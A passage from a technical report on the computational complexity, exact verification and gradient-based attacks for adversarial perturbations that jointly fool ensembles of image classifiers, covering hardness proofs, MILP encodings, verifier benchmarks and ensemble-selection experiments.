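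| 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.5 | wrong | 1 and 1 | wrong (tie) |
| 0.7 | 0.3 and 0.7 | wrong | 1 and 0.9 | correct |

Only v = 0.5 fools both, and it is the only one of the three values between 0.3 and 0.6.

For a constraint on input k, g returns the coordinate v_k. For a constraint on an output, g is the given network restricted to that output. With n inputs and m outputs, the ensemble has 2(n + m) members. The budget only needs to include every input vector that meets the input constraints. For the ℓ1 norm, a budget equal to the sum of the intervals' upper ends is enough.

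### Eight members for two clauses

The formula (a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c) illustrates how many members of this ensemble the attacker actually has to fool. Sälzer and Lange's one-layer network computes a function y. When the inputs are between 0 and 1, y equals 3/2 exactly when they encode a satisfying assignment. Because the network has three inputs and one output, the reduction produces eight members. Six of them together require each input to lie between 0 and 1, and the other two together require y to equal 3/2.

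The perturbation (1, 0, 0) encodes a satisfying assignment and fools all eight members. Only the member that checks whether a is at least 0 outputs label 2. The other seven err because of ties.

At the clean input, y is 1/2, and seven of the eight members already err. Only the member that checks whether y is at least 3/2 is correct. Gross and colleagues allow this because they do not assume that classifiers are perfect on clean data. The attacker therefore has one member left to fool, and the other seven only restrict which perturbations work.

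Sälzer and Lange's first repair of the 3-SAT reduction requires |x − 1/2| − 1/2 to equal 0 for every variable. This doesn't work for the networks in the 2020 proof, because a ReLU on the output turns all negative values into 0, so every x between 0 and 1 would meet the requirement. Requiring |x − 1/2| to equal 1/2 avoids the problem.

### Attacks with value 1

The reduction asks for a perturbation that fools every member, while Theorem 1 is about randomized attacks. Lemma 2 connects the two. On a data set X, a deterministic attack δ assigns one perturbation to each data point, and M_c(δ) counts the points that member c then misclassifies. If a randomized attack uses δ with probability P(δ), its misclassification value is the smallest value, over all members c, of

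Σ_δ P(δ)·M_c(δ) / |X|.

The argument for a single data point also applies to a set X. An attack can fool a member on at most |X| points, so an attack with value 1 can randomize only over deterministic attacks that fool every member on every point. The attacker can therefore pick any one of these deterministic attacks and always use it.

Suppose there are four data points and the attacker uses a second attack with probability 0.1. If the second attack leaves one member correct on one point, that member's error rate is 0.9 + 0.1 × 3/4 = 0.975, so the value is below 1.

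Gross and colleagues therefore set α = 1 in the reduction. Smaller positive thresholds are no easier in general. If the ensemble has one network and there is one data point, the best value is either 0 or 1, so the answer is the same for every α with 0 < α ≤ 1. Because attacking a single ReLU network is NP-hard, the problem is NP-hard for each of these thresholds.

### Negative inputs

To check an input constraint, the proof uses a network whose weight matrix is the identity. A ReLU follows, so the network returns max(0, v_k) instead of v_k. Gross and colleagues note that it computes the identity only on non-negative numbers, but a budget around the origin also allows negative ones. If v_k = −0.75, the members for input k receive 0, while the members for the outputs receive −0.75.

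As a result, the printed reduction can turn a no-instance into a yes-instance. The following counterexample is new here. Take the network f(x) = max(0, −x), with the interval from 0 to 1 for its input and from 0.5 to 1 for its output. Every allowed input gives the output 0, so the answer is no. With a budget of 1, however, v = −0.75 fools all four members:

| Constraint | Scores for labels 1 and 2 | Member is |
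|---|---|---|
| input at least 0 | 0 and 0 | wrong (tie) |
| input at most 1 | 1 and 1 | wrong (tie) |
| output at least 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.75 | wrong |
| output at most 1 | 1 and 1 | wrong (tie) |

The same failure can occur for networks that encode formulas. Joining all eight clauses on a, b and c with the clause (not d or not e or not f) gives an unsatisfiable formula, so the one-layer network for these six variables never reaches the required output of 3 when its inputs are between 0 and 1. But if d is −1 and every other input is 0, the term |d − 1/2| is 3/2, which is 1 more than its maximum for an allowed input. This offsets the one false clause, (a or b or c), and the output is 3. The perturbation fools all 14 members even though no assignment satisfies the formula.

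Passing the given network's input through the same ReLU layer repairs the proof. The output members then compute f(max(0, v)), with the maximum taken in each coordinate. If a perturbation v fools every member, then x = max(0, v) meets the input constraints and f(x) meets the output constraints. Conversely, any solution x is non-negative, so the extra layer leaves it unchanged. In the first counterexample, the output members now receive 0 instead of −0.75. The member for "output at least 0.5" then has scores of 0.5 and 0, and its classification is correct.

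### Hardness without ties

The proof also depends on counting ties as errors. A program that breaks ties by returning the first tied label would return label 1, the correct label. Then c_u would be correct everywhere, and no ensemble from the reduction would have a joint perturbation, whatever the formula.

A simpler version of c_u removes most of the ties. It gives label 1 the score g(v) and label 2 the score u. In the earlier example with u = 0.6, the scores are 0.2 and 0.6 at v = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 at v = 0.5, and 0.7 and 0.6 at v = 0.7. This classifier outputs label 2 when g(v) is below u, ties only when g(v) = u, and needs one layer fewer than the original.

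The remaining ties matter when a constraint requires an exact value, such as y = 3/2. One member outputs label 2 only when y > 3/2 and the other only when y < 3/2, so one perturbation can fool both only through ties. Any other choice of ReLU networks would also need ties to enforce the exact value, because a network's scores are continuous. If a wrong label has strictly the highest score at some v, it also does at all v close enough to it, including some where y is not 3/2.

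However, the constraint does not need to be exact. A single member that gives label 1 the constant score n/2 − 1/2 and label 2 the score y is enough, as in the attack built earlier from the one-layer network.

The members that check the inputs are also unnecessary. The network can first replace each coordinate v_k by

1 − max(0, 1 − max(0, v_k)),

which leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged and moves all others to the nearer end of that range. A perturbation outside the range then gains the attacker nothing. For the two-clause formula, label 2 scores 0.5 at the clean input, compared with 1 for label 1.

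The member classifies the clean input correctly unless setting every variable to false satisfies the formula. The reduction can check for this case first and output a fixed yes-instance if it occurs. Theorem 1 therefore holds for an ensemble with one member and one correctly classified data point, under any rule for breaking ties. The construction with three ReLUs per clause showed that hardness without ties also holds when every member is tiny.

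### Merging an ensemble into one network

Attacking an ensemble is at least as hard as attacking one network, since a single network is an ensemble with one member. For ReLU networks, attacking an ensemble is also no harder, because a fast algorithm can merge the members into one network that misclassifies an input exactly when every member does.

For member i, define the error margin e_i(v) as the highest score of a wrong label minus the score of the true label. If ties count as errors, the member errs exactly when e_i(v) is at least 0. All members err exactly when the smallest of their margins is at least 0. A network can compute the smaller or the larger of two numbers with a single comparison, because

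min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b) and max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b).

With the simpler version of c_u, the constraint 0.3 ≤ v ≤ 0.6 has margins v − 0.3 and 0.6 − v. At v = 0.5 they are 0.2 and 0.1, and the formula gives a minimum of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so both members err. At v = 0.7 they are 0.4 and −0.1, and the minimum is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so at least one member is correct.

The merged network contains a copy of every member. It uses the formula for max to find each member's highest score for a wrong label and the formula for min to find the smallest margin. A margin can be negative, and an ordinary ReLU would turn a negative margin into 0. Sälzer and Lange show how to avoid this by replacing a node that passes on a value t with two ReLUs, because t = max(0, t) − max(0, −t). If e is the smallest margin, the last layer gives the wrong label the score max(0, e) and the true label the score max(0,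 −e).

The translation changes neither the input nor the budget. For five members of equal depth with ten labels each, it adds fewer than 200 ReLUs, however large the members are. The merged network is useful for analysis but would make a poor defence, because although it is wrong only when every member is wrong, it can output the right label only if that label is supplied in advance.

A similar translation works for fooling *at least* K members of equal weight. The network computes the K-th largest margin instead of the smallest, and this margin is at least 0 exactly when K or more members err. The network can sort the margins by comparing and swapping pairs, which takes at most m(m − 1)/2 comparisons for m members. For the three classifiers in the plane, the perturbation −w₃ gives margins of 0, 0 and −1.5. The second-largest is 0 and the smallest is negative, so exactly two members err.

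*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* calls a class of models closed under ensemble construction if an algorithm can turn any ensemble from the class into an equivalent single model in polynomial time. The paper shows that neural networks have this property for ensembles that vote, so explaining a voting ensemble of networks is in the same complexity class as explaining one network. Linear models and decision trees lack the property unless P = NP. The merged network extends this idea from voting to joint perturbations, with real-valued inputs.

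### Short evidence for a joint perturbation

The problem of finding a joint perturbation is in NP for ReLU networks with rational weights. The evidence for a *yes* consists of Sälzer and Lange's activation bit for each ReLU and one wrong label for each member, as for linear members with four labels. Once these are fixed, all conditions on v are linear under an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ budget, so a linear program can check in polynomial time whether some v meets them. If ties do not count as errors, the program can maximize the margin t by which every chosen wrong label must beat the true one, and the checker then tests whether t is positive. For an ℓ2 budget, a quadratic program finds the shortest v that meets the other conditions, and the checker compares its length with the budget.

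The same evidence works for the weight question if it also lists the members that v fools and the checker adds up their weights. So the weight question for ReLU networks is also NP-complete, even when the weights are unequal and sorting the margins isn't enough.

An exact algorithm can try every combination of ReLU states (active or inactive) and wrong labels. For m members with R ReLUs in total and k labels each, it solves at most 2^R·(k − 1)^m linear programs. Five networks with 10 ReLUs and 10 labels each already allow about 7 × 10¹⁹ combinations.

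A mixed-integer linear program can represent these choices with 0/1 variables, so a solver does not have to list them. Sälzer and Lange point out that this encoding needs upper and lower bounds on the value entering each ReLU, which exist in general only if the inputs are bounded. An attack's budget bounds the inputs.

### When an ensemble adds hardness

The effect of combining classifiers depends on how hard each one is to attack alone. The table lists the results so far for an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ budget, where P means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

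| Members | Fool one member | Fool all members | Fool at least a given share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two labels | P | P | NP-complete |
| Linear, four labels | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Decision trees | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| ReLU networks with three hidden units | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| ReLU networks of any size | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

A single ReLU network with no size limit can encode a whole formula, so adding members to the ensemble only makes the instance larger. For linear members with four labels, decision trees and very small networks, the joint question is hard because the ensemble combines several members.

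Research on explanations finds a similar contrast. One common question is whether changing a given number of features can change a model's prediction. According to *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, this is easy to decide for a single tree or linear model but NP-complete for a voting ensemble of either, even when every member has constant size. For neural networks, it is NP-complete with one model or many. Artelt and colleagues list the same pattern in their review of counterfactual explanations, with only the results for ReLU networks staying in the same complexity class when a single model becomes an ensemble.

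### How many perturbations a randomized attack needs

When α is below 1, an attacker may need several perturbations. Gross and colleagues bound this number in Proposition 1, which shows that for |X| data points and |C| members, any randomized attack has an equivalent that uses at most (|X| + 1)^|C| deterministic attacks.

The proof represents each deterministic attack as a list of its counts M_c(δ), one per member. Each count is a whole number from 0 to |X|, so there are (|X| + 1)^|C| possible lists. If two attacks have the same list, the attacker can drop one and add its probability to the other without changing any member's error rate. With four data points and three members, at most 5³ = 125 attacks remain.

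Carathéodory's theorem gives a much smaller bound of |C|. This argument is the report's own and does not appear in the paper. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages. The theorem is that, in d dimensions, every point of the hull is a weighted average of at most d + 1 points of the set.

1. Describe each deterministic attack by a vector with one entry per member, the share of data points that this member misclassifies. These vectors lie in a space with |C| dimensions.
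2. The error rates under a randomized attack are a weighted average of these vectors, so they form a point in the convex hull. By Carathéodory's theorem, |C| + 1 attacks are enough to produce exactly the same rates.
3. The attacker does not need the same rates, only rates that are at least as high. Increase all of them by the same amount until any further increase would leave the hull.
4. The resulting point is on the boundary of the hull, in a flat part with at most |C| − 1 dimensions. Applying the theorem there shows that |C| attacks are enough.

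With three members, the attacker needs at most 3 deterministic attacks, compared with 125 under Proposition 1, and the bound no longer depends on the number of data points. The new attack may have a higher value than the original, whereas Proposition 1 preserves the value, but this doesn't affect whether some attack reaches α.

No smaller bound holds in general. For the three classifiers in the plane with an ℓ2 budget of 0.8, each perturbation fools at most one member, so the attacker needs three to give every member a positive error rate. Against the eight members built from all the clauses on three variables, the attacker needs eight perturbations to reach the best value of 7/8, and can reach at most 6/7 with seven of the eight corners.

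The smaller bound also reduces the computation needed for exact verification. Gross and colleagues' solver must fix the number of deterministic attacks in advance, and it evaluates every member on every data point for each attack. To rule out all randomized attacks on three members and four data points, it would need to represent 125 × 4 × 3 = 1,500 network evaluations under Proposition 1, but only 36 under the smaller bound.

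An attacker who accepts a value slightly below the best can sometimes use fewer than |C| perturbations. *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* considers a player who draws k options at random from an optimal strategy and then chooses among them with equal probability. If the payoffs are between 0 and 1 and the opponent has c options, at least one possible draw comes within δ of the best value when k is larger than ln(c)/(2δ²). For the attacker, c is the number of ensemble members. With δ = 0.1, the formula gives 55 perturbations for three members and 346 for a thousand, so it improves on |C| only for ensembles of more than about 280 members. The multiplicative-weights attack of Perdomo and Singer also needs a number of perturbations proportional to ln(c)/δ².

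Perdomo and Singer describe their attack for a single data point and say that this loses no generality, because the attacker can perturb each point independently. This is true if the defender may choose a different member for each point. In Gross and colleagues' definition, the defender chooses one member for the whole data set, so the points can't be treated separately. If the attacker can fool only member 1 at one data point and only member 2 at another, each point on its own has a value of 0. But over the two points together, each member errs on one, so a single deterministic attack has a value of 1/2.

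Gross and colleagues show only that the problem in Theorem 1 is NP-hard, but the bound of |C| implies that it is NP-complete. A certificate for a *yes* answer lists at most |C| deterministic attacks and, for each attack and data point, the members that err, with their activation patterns and wrong labels. Linear programs check that suitable perturbations exist, and one more finds probabilities that give every member an error rate of at least α. All of this has polynomial length, so the problem is in NP. The bound in Proposition 1 is too weak for this argument because a list of (|X| + 1)^|C| attacks grows exponentially with the number of members.

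## Exact solvers on small ensembles

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can represent every combination of ReLU states and wrong labels, and a good solver rules out many of them at once. The worst-case running time is still exponential, but Gross and colleagues solved most of their test cases, each with two or three small networks, within minutes. Verifiers for single networks have improved greatly since then, though the main competition for these tools still includes no test cases with joint perturbations.

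### Writing the search as a MILP

The program has one real-valued variable for each entry of the perturbation v, which all members share, and further variables for the neurons of each member. The constraints do four things:

1. They keep v within the budget. For ℓ1 and ℓ∞ these constraints are linear, exactly as for linear members.
2. They compute the weighted sum that enters each neuron, which takes one linear equation per neuron.
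3. They force the output of each ReLU to equal max(0, t), where t is the value that enters it.
4. They require every member to err.

The third step needs the 0/1 variables. Suppose that t lies between L and U for every perturbation within the budget, with L < 0 < U. The program adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and puts four constraints on the output y:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ U·a, y ≤ t − L·(1 − a).

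If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = t, and the first then requires t ≥ 0. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second requires t ≤ 0. Constraints like the last two are called "big-M" constraints because a large constant keeps them from binding when they should not apply. Propagating the range of each input coordinate through the layers gives valid values of L and U. Stable ReLUs, which are always active or always inactive within the budget, need no 0/1 variable.

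In the fourth step, a member with two labels errs if the wrong label's score is at least the true label's score, so ties count as errors. With more labels, each wrong label k gets a 0/1 variable e_k, and exactly one of these variables must equal 1. The program requires s_k ≥ s_true − M(1 − e_k) for each k. Here s_k and s_true are the scores of label k and the true label, and M is large enough that the constraint has no effect when e_k = 0.

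### Two members with one neuron each

Take the clean input (0, 0) and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.8. Both members give the true label a constant score of 1. Member 1 gives the wrong label the score max(0, v₁ + v₂), and member 2 gives it max(0, v₁ − v₂). Each value that enters a ReLU lies between −1.6 and 1.6, so the whole program is:

- −0.8 ≤ v₁ ≤ 0.8 and −0.8 ≤ v₂ ≤ 0.8
- y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≥ v₁ + v₂, y₁ ≤ 1.6a₁, y₁ ≤ v₁ + v₂ + 1.6(1 − a₁)
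- y₂ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ v₁ − v₂, y₂ ≤ 1.6a₂, y₂ ≤ v₁ − v₂ + 1.6(1 − a₂)
- y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≥ 1
- a₁ and a₂ are 0 or 1

The attacker can fool member 1 with (0.5, 0.5) and member 2 with (0.5, −0.5). To fool both, v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂ must each be at least 1, so v₁ must be at least 1, which exceeds the budget. (Members this simple do not really need 0/1 variables, since each one's vulnerability region is convex.)

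A solver reaches the same conclusion by branch and bound. It first lets a₁ and a₂ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If that program has no solution, neither does the original. If the solution gives a₁ or a₂ a fractional value, the solver picks one of these variables and tries 0 and 1 separately.

| Values fixed so far | Result of the linear program |
|---|---|
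| none | solution at v = (0.4, 0), with a₁ = a₂ = 0.625 |
| a₁ = 0 | no solution, because y₁ cannot exceed 0 |
| a₁ = 1 | solution at v = (0.7, 0.3), with a₂ = 0.625 |
| a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0 | no solution, because y₂ cannot exceed 0 |
| a₁ = 1, a₂ = 1 | no solution, because v₁ would have to be at least 1 |

Every branch ends without a solution, which proves that no joint perturbation exists. With a budget of 1 and the constants increased from 1.6 to 2, the program has exactly one solution for v, (1, 0), where both members tie.

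The constants strongly affect speed. With 100 in place of 1.6, the program is still correct, but its first linear program has a solution even at v = 0, so it provides no useful information. Very large constants can also produce wrong answers, because solvers work with rounded numbers and accept a value such as 0.00001 as 0. With a constant of a million, a supposedly inactive ReLU could then output 10.

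The method also works on small networks built as in a hardness proof. Soltanalian turned 18 random 3-SAT formulas into networks with 72 to 188 ReLUs, and solving a big-M program for each network gave the maximum output expected from his theorem, up to rounding error. But the formulas had at most seven variables, so it would have been easy to try every assignment, of which there were at most 128 per formula.

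### Adding probabilities

To encode a randomized attack, the program needs a separate perturbation for each deterministic attack and each image, and a copy of every member's neurons for each perturbation. It also contains the attacks' probabilities p₁, p₂, …, which are non-negative and sum to 1. For each attack, image and member, a 0/1 variable z records whether the member errs. Fixing z = 1 everywhere would require every member to err, as in the joint question. If z is free, the error condition has to hold only where z = 1.

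Member c's error rate is the sum of p·z over all attacks and images, divided by the number of images. The value of the attack is at least α if this rate is at least α for every member. But p·z is a product of two unknowns, which a linear program does not allow. Gross and colleagues replace it with a variable r between 0 and 1 and three constraints:

r ≥ p − 2(1 − z), r ≤ p + 2(1 − z), r ≤ 2z.

If z = 1, the first two constraints force r = p. If z = 0, the third forces r = 0. In the two-member example, the perturbations (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), each chosen with probability 1/2, give both members an error rate of 1/2.

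The solver must know the number of attacks in advance. To find the best attack rather than just one that reaches α, Gross and colleagues maximize the *sum* of the members' error rates, though they acknowledge that the definition uses the smallest rate. Attacks with the same sum can have very different smallest rates. For the three classifiers in the plane at budget 1, choosing among the three corners with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gives error rates of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. These add up to 2, the same as for the uniform choice, but the smallest rate is 0.2 instead of 2/3. Adding a variable t, requiring every member's error rate to be at least t, and maximizing t fixes this and keeps the program linear.

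### The experiments of 2020

Gross and colleagues compared two exact solvers, the commercial MILP solver Gurobi and the SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver Z3. Z3 accepts formulas that combine arithmetic constraints with "and", "or" and "not", so it needs no big-M constraints. Each of the 29 benchmarks used two or three networks and two or four images of 6 × 6 to 10 × 10 pixels. Each network was trained to distinguish two handwritten digits or two traffic signs. The time limit was 7,200 seconds.

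| Solver | Attack found | Proved "robust" | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 4 | 0 | 25 |
| Gurobi | 19 | 8 | 2 |

Gurobi's proofs took between 4 and 120 seconds. Most of its attacks took less than 150 seconds, but one took 739. Maximizing the error on that same benchmark took Gurobi only 94 seconds, which illustrates how erratic MILP running times can be. Z3 finished four benchmarks and found stronger attacks than Gurobi on three of them, but Gurobi was only checking whether some attack reached α and could stop at the first one.

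The budgets make these results look better than they are. Gurobi found attacks only at ℓ1 budgets of at least 50, and completed proofs only at budgets of at most 0.3. On an 8 × 8 image, a budget of 60 allows an average change of 0.94 per pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is enough to turn most digits into another digit, and the printed constraints do not keep pixels within a valid range. On a 6 × 6 image, a budget of 0.3 allows an average change of less than 0.01 per pixel. No benchmark uses a budget between these extremes, where joint perturbations begin to appear. Gurobi timed out twice, both times on traffic signs, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.01.

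When Gurobi optimized against all members together, it reached a value of 1 on all 19 benchmarks with an attack. Attacks computed for single members did worse. The "uniform attacker", which computes the best attack on each member separately and picks one of them at random, had a value of 1/3 on all 19. The "best deterministic attacker", which always uses whichever of these attacks works best against the whole ensemble, had values from 0.25 to 0.75.

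A value of 1 never requires randomization, so in each of these benchmarks a single deterministic attack fools all three members on all four images, and none of them shows a case where randomizing helps. Each member can be fooled on all four images, so its own attack contributes 1/3 to its error rate. A value of exactly 1/3 therefore means that some member resists both of the other attacks on every image. This happened in every benchmark, even though every image had a perturbation that fools all three members. The separate attacks were not designed to find these joint perturbations, because each optimization ignored the other two members.

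### What the "robust" verdicts prove

Gross and colleagues call an ensemble robust if every randomized attack within the budget has a value *below* α. Six of the eight robust verdicts are for α = 1, where robustness means only that no attack fools every member on every image. This holds if even one image has no single perturbation that fools all the members. An attacker who can fool all three members on the other three images still reaches a value of 0.75.

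These six programs were also much larger than necessary. For α = 1, one perturbation per image is enough, and each image can have its own program. One benchmark allowed 30 deterministic attacks on four images and three members, which requires 360 copies of a network in a single program. Four programs with three copies each would be enough. The benchmark took 120 seconds, and a similar one with 27 attacks took 108, or about four seconds per attack in both cases.

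The other two verdicts are for α = 0.9, where the number of attacks does matter. Benchmark 22 has three members and four images but allows only two deterministic attacks. If no deterministic attack fools every member on every image, each of the two leaves at least one member correct on at least one image. The attacker does best when the two attacks are equally likely and leave different members correct. Each of these members is then correct on a quarter of the images half the time, so the value is at most 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

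Two attacks can therefore reach 0.9 only if 1 is possible, so the verdict at 0.9 proves no more than a verdict at 1 would. Three attacks can reach 0.9 even when 1 is impossible. Suppose that on one image any two members can be fooled together but never all three, as with the three classifiers in the plane, and that the other three images have joint perturbations. If each attack leaves a different member correct on the difficult image, and the attacker picks each attack with probability 1/3, every member's error rate is 1 − 1/12, or about 0.917. Such an ensemble would pass benchmark 22 as "robust" and still violate the definition.

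Benchmark 23 allows seven attacks on three members. Its verdict satisfies the definition because an attacker never needs more deterministic attacks than there are members, even though seven is below the bound of 125 that Gross and colleagues prove. Benchmarks 22 and 23 both use three networks that distinguish sevens from eights, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.3 respectively. If the networks and images are the same, benchmark 23 also answers the question that benchmark 22 left open.

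### Choosing members that rarely err together

An exact solver can also help build an ensemble. Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022), in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, used one to find and replace members that tend to err together. They trained ten networks, each with only 30 ReLUs, on MNIST handwritten digits and divided them into two ensembles of five. They picked 200 images of the digit zero that all ten networks classified correctly. The verifier Marabou then searched for a perturbation that fools both members of a pair, for each pair within an ensemble, each image and each of six ℓ∞ budgets.

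To do this, it treats the two networks as one, with a shared input and separate outputs, and requires an error in each half, though the wrong labels may differ. To save time, the experiments tested only each network's runner-up, the label with the second-highest score on the clean image. Every joint error Marabou reported is therefore real, but a negative answer does not rule out a joint error involving other labels.

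Adding up the published counts gives the share of the 2,000 queries per ensemble and budget that found a joint error:

| Budget (ℓ∞) | First ensemble | Second ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.02 | 9.9% | 2.4% |
| 0.03 | 32.6% | 9.1% |
| 0.04 | 60.0% | 23.3% |
| 0.05 | 77.9% | 41.4% |
| 0.06 | 87.2% | 59.3% |

All ten networks have the same architecture and test accuracies between 96.29% and 96.57%, so one cannot tell from accuracy that pairs from the first ensemble share errors much more often.

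Amir and colleagues give each member a uniqueness score, equal to 1 minus the average share of images on which it has a joint error with another member. At budget 0.02, network 2 had joint errors in 93 of its 800 queries, so its score was 88.4%, the lowest in the first ensemble, although it was the most accurate of the five. They replaced it with network 9 from the second ensemble, which scored 97.9% in its place. After the swap, the ensemble was robust on more of 200 random test images, which included other digits. Replacing network 5 with network 9 also increased robustness, and moving a low-scoring network into the second ensemble made that ensemble less robust. Two successive swaps on Fashion-MNIST, a clothing-image dataset, gave similar results. Ordinary accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

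The robustness tests after each swap measured the ensemble's averaged prediction, while the scores concern pairs that err together. The success of the swaps is evidence that the two are related, at least for these small networks. If any pair has no joint error within the budget, then no perturbation within the budget fools the whole ensemble, though proving this would require checking all wrong labels. Even if every pair has a joint error, there may still be no perturbation that fools all the classifiers at once, as with the three classifiers in the plane.

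Pairs are much faster to check. Queries about two MNIST networks typically took a few seconds, and about 1% exceeded the two-hour limit. In contrast, 35% of the queries about the average of all five networks were unfinished after 24 hours, although the five networks have only 150 ReLUs in total. The two kinds of query test different properties, so the number of networks may not explain the whole difference in solving time.

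Faster gradient-based searches missed many joint errors. Across 108,000 pairwise queries on both data sets, Marabou found 49,978 joint errors, while the best of three gradient attacks found 27,703. All three attacks adapted early, simple methods, so stronger attacks might find more. Average uniqueness scores for the two MNIST ensembles were 83.1% and 92.5% when calculated from the gradient attacks' counts, compared with about 55% and 77% from exact search.

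### What complete verifiers handle now

A complete verifier always reaches a correct answer given enough time. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, gives a good idea of what they can solve. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers seven tools and 25 sets of benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 instances in the regular track, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample.

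Like a MILP solver, α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound. For each branch, it propagates linear upper and lower bounds through the network's layers instead of solving a linear program, and a GPU can do this for many branches at once. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on this design.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input dimensions that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 |
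| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 categories) | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGGNet16 (large photographs) | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The tools attempted networks of these sizes but did not solve every instance. The VGGNet16 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. The tools had 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both of these benchmarks, removed images that a basic version of its own method could verify.

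Tools now attempt to verify photograph classifiers with millions of parameters, even though Marabou often failed on five networks with 30 ReLUs each. Newer algorithms and hardware are part of the reason. The number of parameters is also a poor measure of difficulty, because running time depends mainly on the number of unstable ReLUs. The CIFAR-100 networks were easier in this respect because their training already used a verifier's bounds. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites a network to have more unstable ReLUs while computing exactly the same function, which makes the same property harder to verify.

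One benchmark consists of 100 networks with one hidden layer that encode random 3-SAT formulas of up to 100 variables. The encoding is similar to Sälzer and Lange's construction. Half the formulas are satisfiable. The benchmark is meant to catch bugs, since the right answers are known in advance.

Rounding errors are a more subtle problem. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that caused an error on one computer but not on another. When they accepted counterexamples that missed by at most one millionth, more of the tools' proofs counted as wrong, and the number of results scored as incorrect rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, which came second, and from 2 to 20 for CORA, which came fourth. Joint perturbations that exist only because of ties, such as (1, 0) in the two-member example at budget 1, are just as sensitive to rounding.

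None of the instances involves an ensemble, because an instance is defined as one property, one network and a time limit. ACAS Xu has 45 networks, but the tools check each one separately. Other benchmarks connect networks with different jobs, such as an image generator and the controller that uses its images, and treat the result as a single network.

Joint perturbations would still fit the competition's format. Amir and colleagues place the members side by side, which is awkward with many labels because the format requires the error condition to be written as a list of alternatives. Five members with ten labels each would need 9⁵ = 59,049 alternatives, one for each combination of wrong labels. Merging the members into one network that outputs the smallest error margin avoids the list and adds few ReLUs.

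A merged network could also benefit from methods that verify many images together. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents BaVerLy, a complete verifier for single classifiers. BaVerLy groups images on which a network performs similar computations, then analyses them separately up to an intermediate layer and together from there on. If the joint proof fails, it removes one suspicious image, checks that image alone and continues with the rest. This made verification 2.3 times as fast on average, and up to 4.1 times as fast, for networks trained on digits and small photographs. The speedup depends on finding images that a network processes similarly, and in a merged network every member would have to process them similarly.

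## Attack algorithms that fool several networks at once

Complete verifiers still scale poorly to ensembles of large networks, so researchers mostly test such ensembles with attack algorithms. These algorithms use gradients to search for a perturbation that causes errors, and they run on networks of any size. When an attack fails, a perturbation that fools every member may still exist. On trained image classifiers, the better algorithms have often found one, even for ensembles that looked robust under simpler attacks.

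### Why attacking the average leaves members correct

The simplest attack targets the average of the members' scores as if it were a single classifier. It stops as soon as the average errs, which can happen when only a few members are confidently wrong. Perdomo and Singer identify a second weakness, which comes from the gradient. If the members are two-label linear classifiers with weight vectors w₁, …, w_m, and their scores are averaged with weights p₁, …, p_m, the gradient of the averaged score is p₁w₁ + … + p_mw_m at every input. Members that already err therefore influence the perturbation as much as before, which gains the attacker nothing, and the attack never gives more weight to the members that are still correct.

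Another common attack maximizes the members' average loss. For randomized ensembles, it is called adaptive projected gradient descent, or adaptive PGD. Its usual loss function, cross-entropy, keeps growing as a member becomes more confident in a wrong answer. It also grows when the perturbation moves the input closer to a decision boundary without reaching it.

This can fail even with two linear members in the plane. Suppose member 1 errs when v₁ ≥ 0.9, member 2 errs when v₂ ≥ 0.9, and the ℓ2 budget is 1. Fooling both would take a norm of at least 1.27, but (1, 0) fools member 1 and (0, 1) fools member 2. If the members' scores for the wrong label are v₁ − 0.9 and v₂ − 0.9, the average cross-entropy loss is 0.54 at each of these points and 0.60 at (0.71, 0.71), which fools neither member. Adaptive PGD converges to (0.71, 0.71) from any starting point, so the ensemble appears perfectly robust.

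Dbouk and Shanbhag, in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, prove that adaptive PGD can fail to fool any member of an ensemble. Their example uses two linear classifiers with opposite weight vectors, whose gradients cancel at the clean input, so the attack never moves. The proof requires the gradients to cancel exactly at the starting point. After a slight random displacement, the attack would move away from the centre and fool one of the two classifiers. The failure at (0.71, 0.71) is more serious because the loss is highest there, so a more thorough search for the maximum makes the attack more certain to fail.

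### Shifting weight to the members that resist

Perdomo and Singer's method runs an attack repeatedly and gives more weight to the members that withstand it:

1. Start with equal weights on all members.
2. Find a perturbation within the budget that fools members with the largest total weight.
3. Multiply the weight of every member it fools by 1 − β, for a fixed number β between 0 and 1, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
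4. After T rounds, attack with one of the T perturbations, chosen uniformly at random.

Their experiments used T = 30, which gives β ≈ 0.23 for five members. Suppose that one perturbation fools members 1 to 4 and another fools only member 5. The attacker chooses the first perturbation in the first round, and member 5's weight rises from 0.20 to about 0.25. After six rounds member 5 outweighs the other four together, so the attacker switches to the second perturbation.

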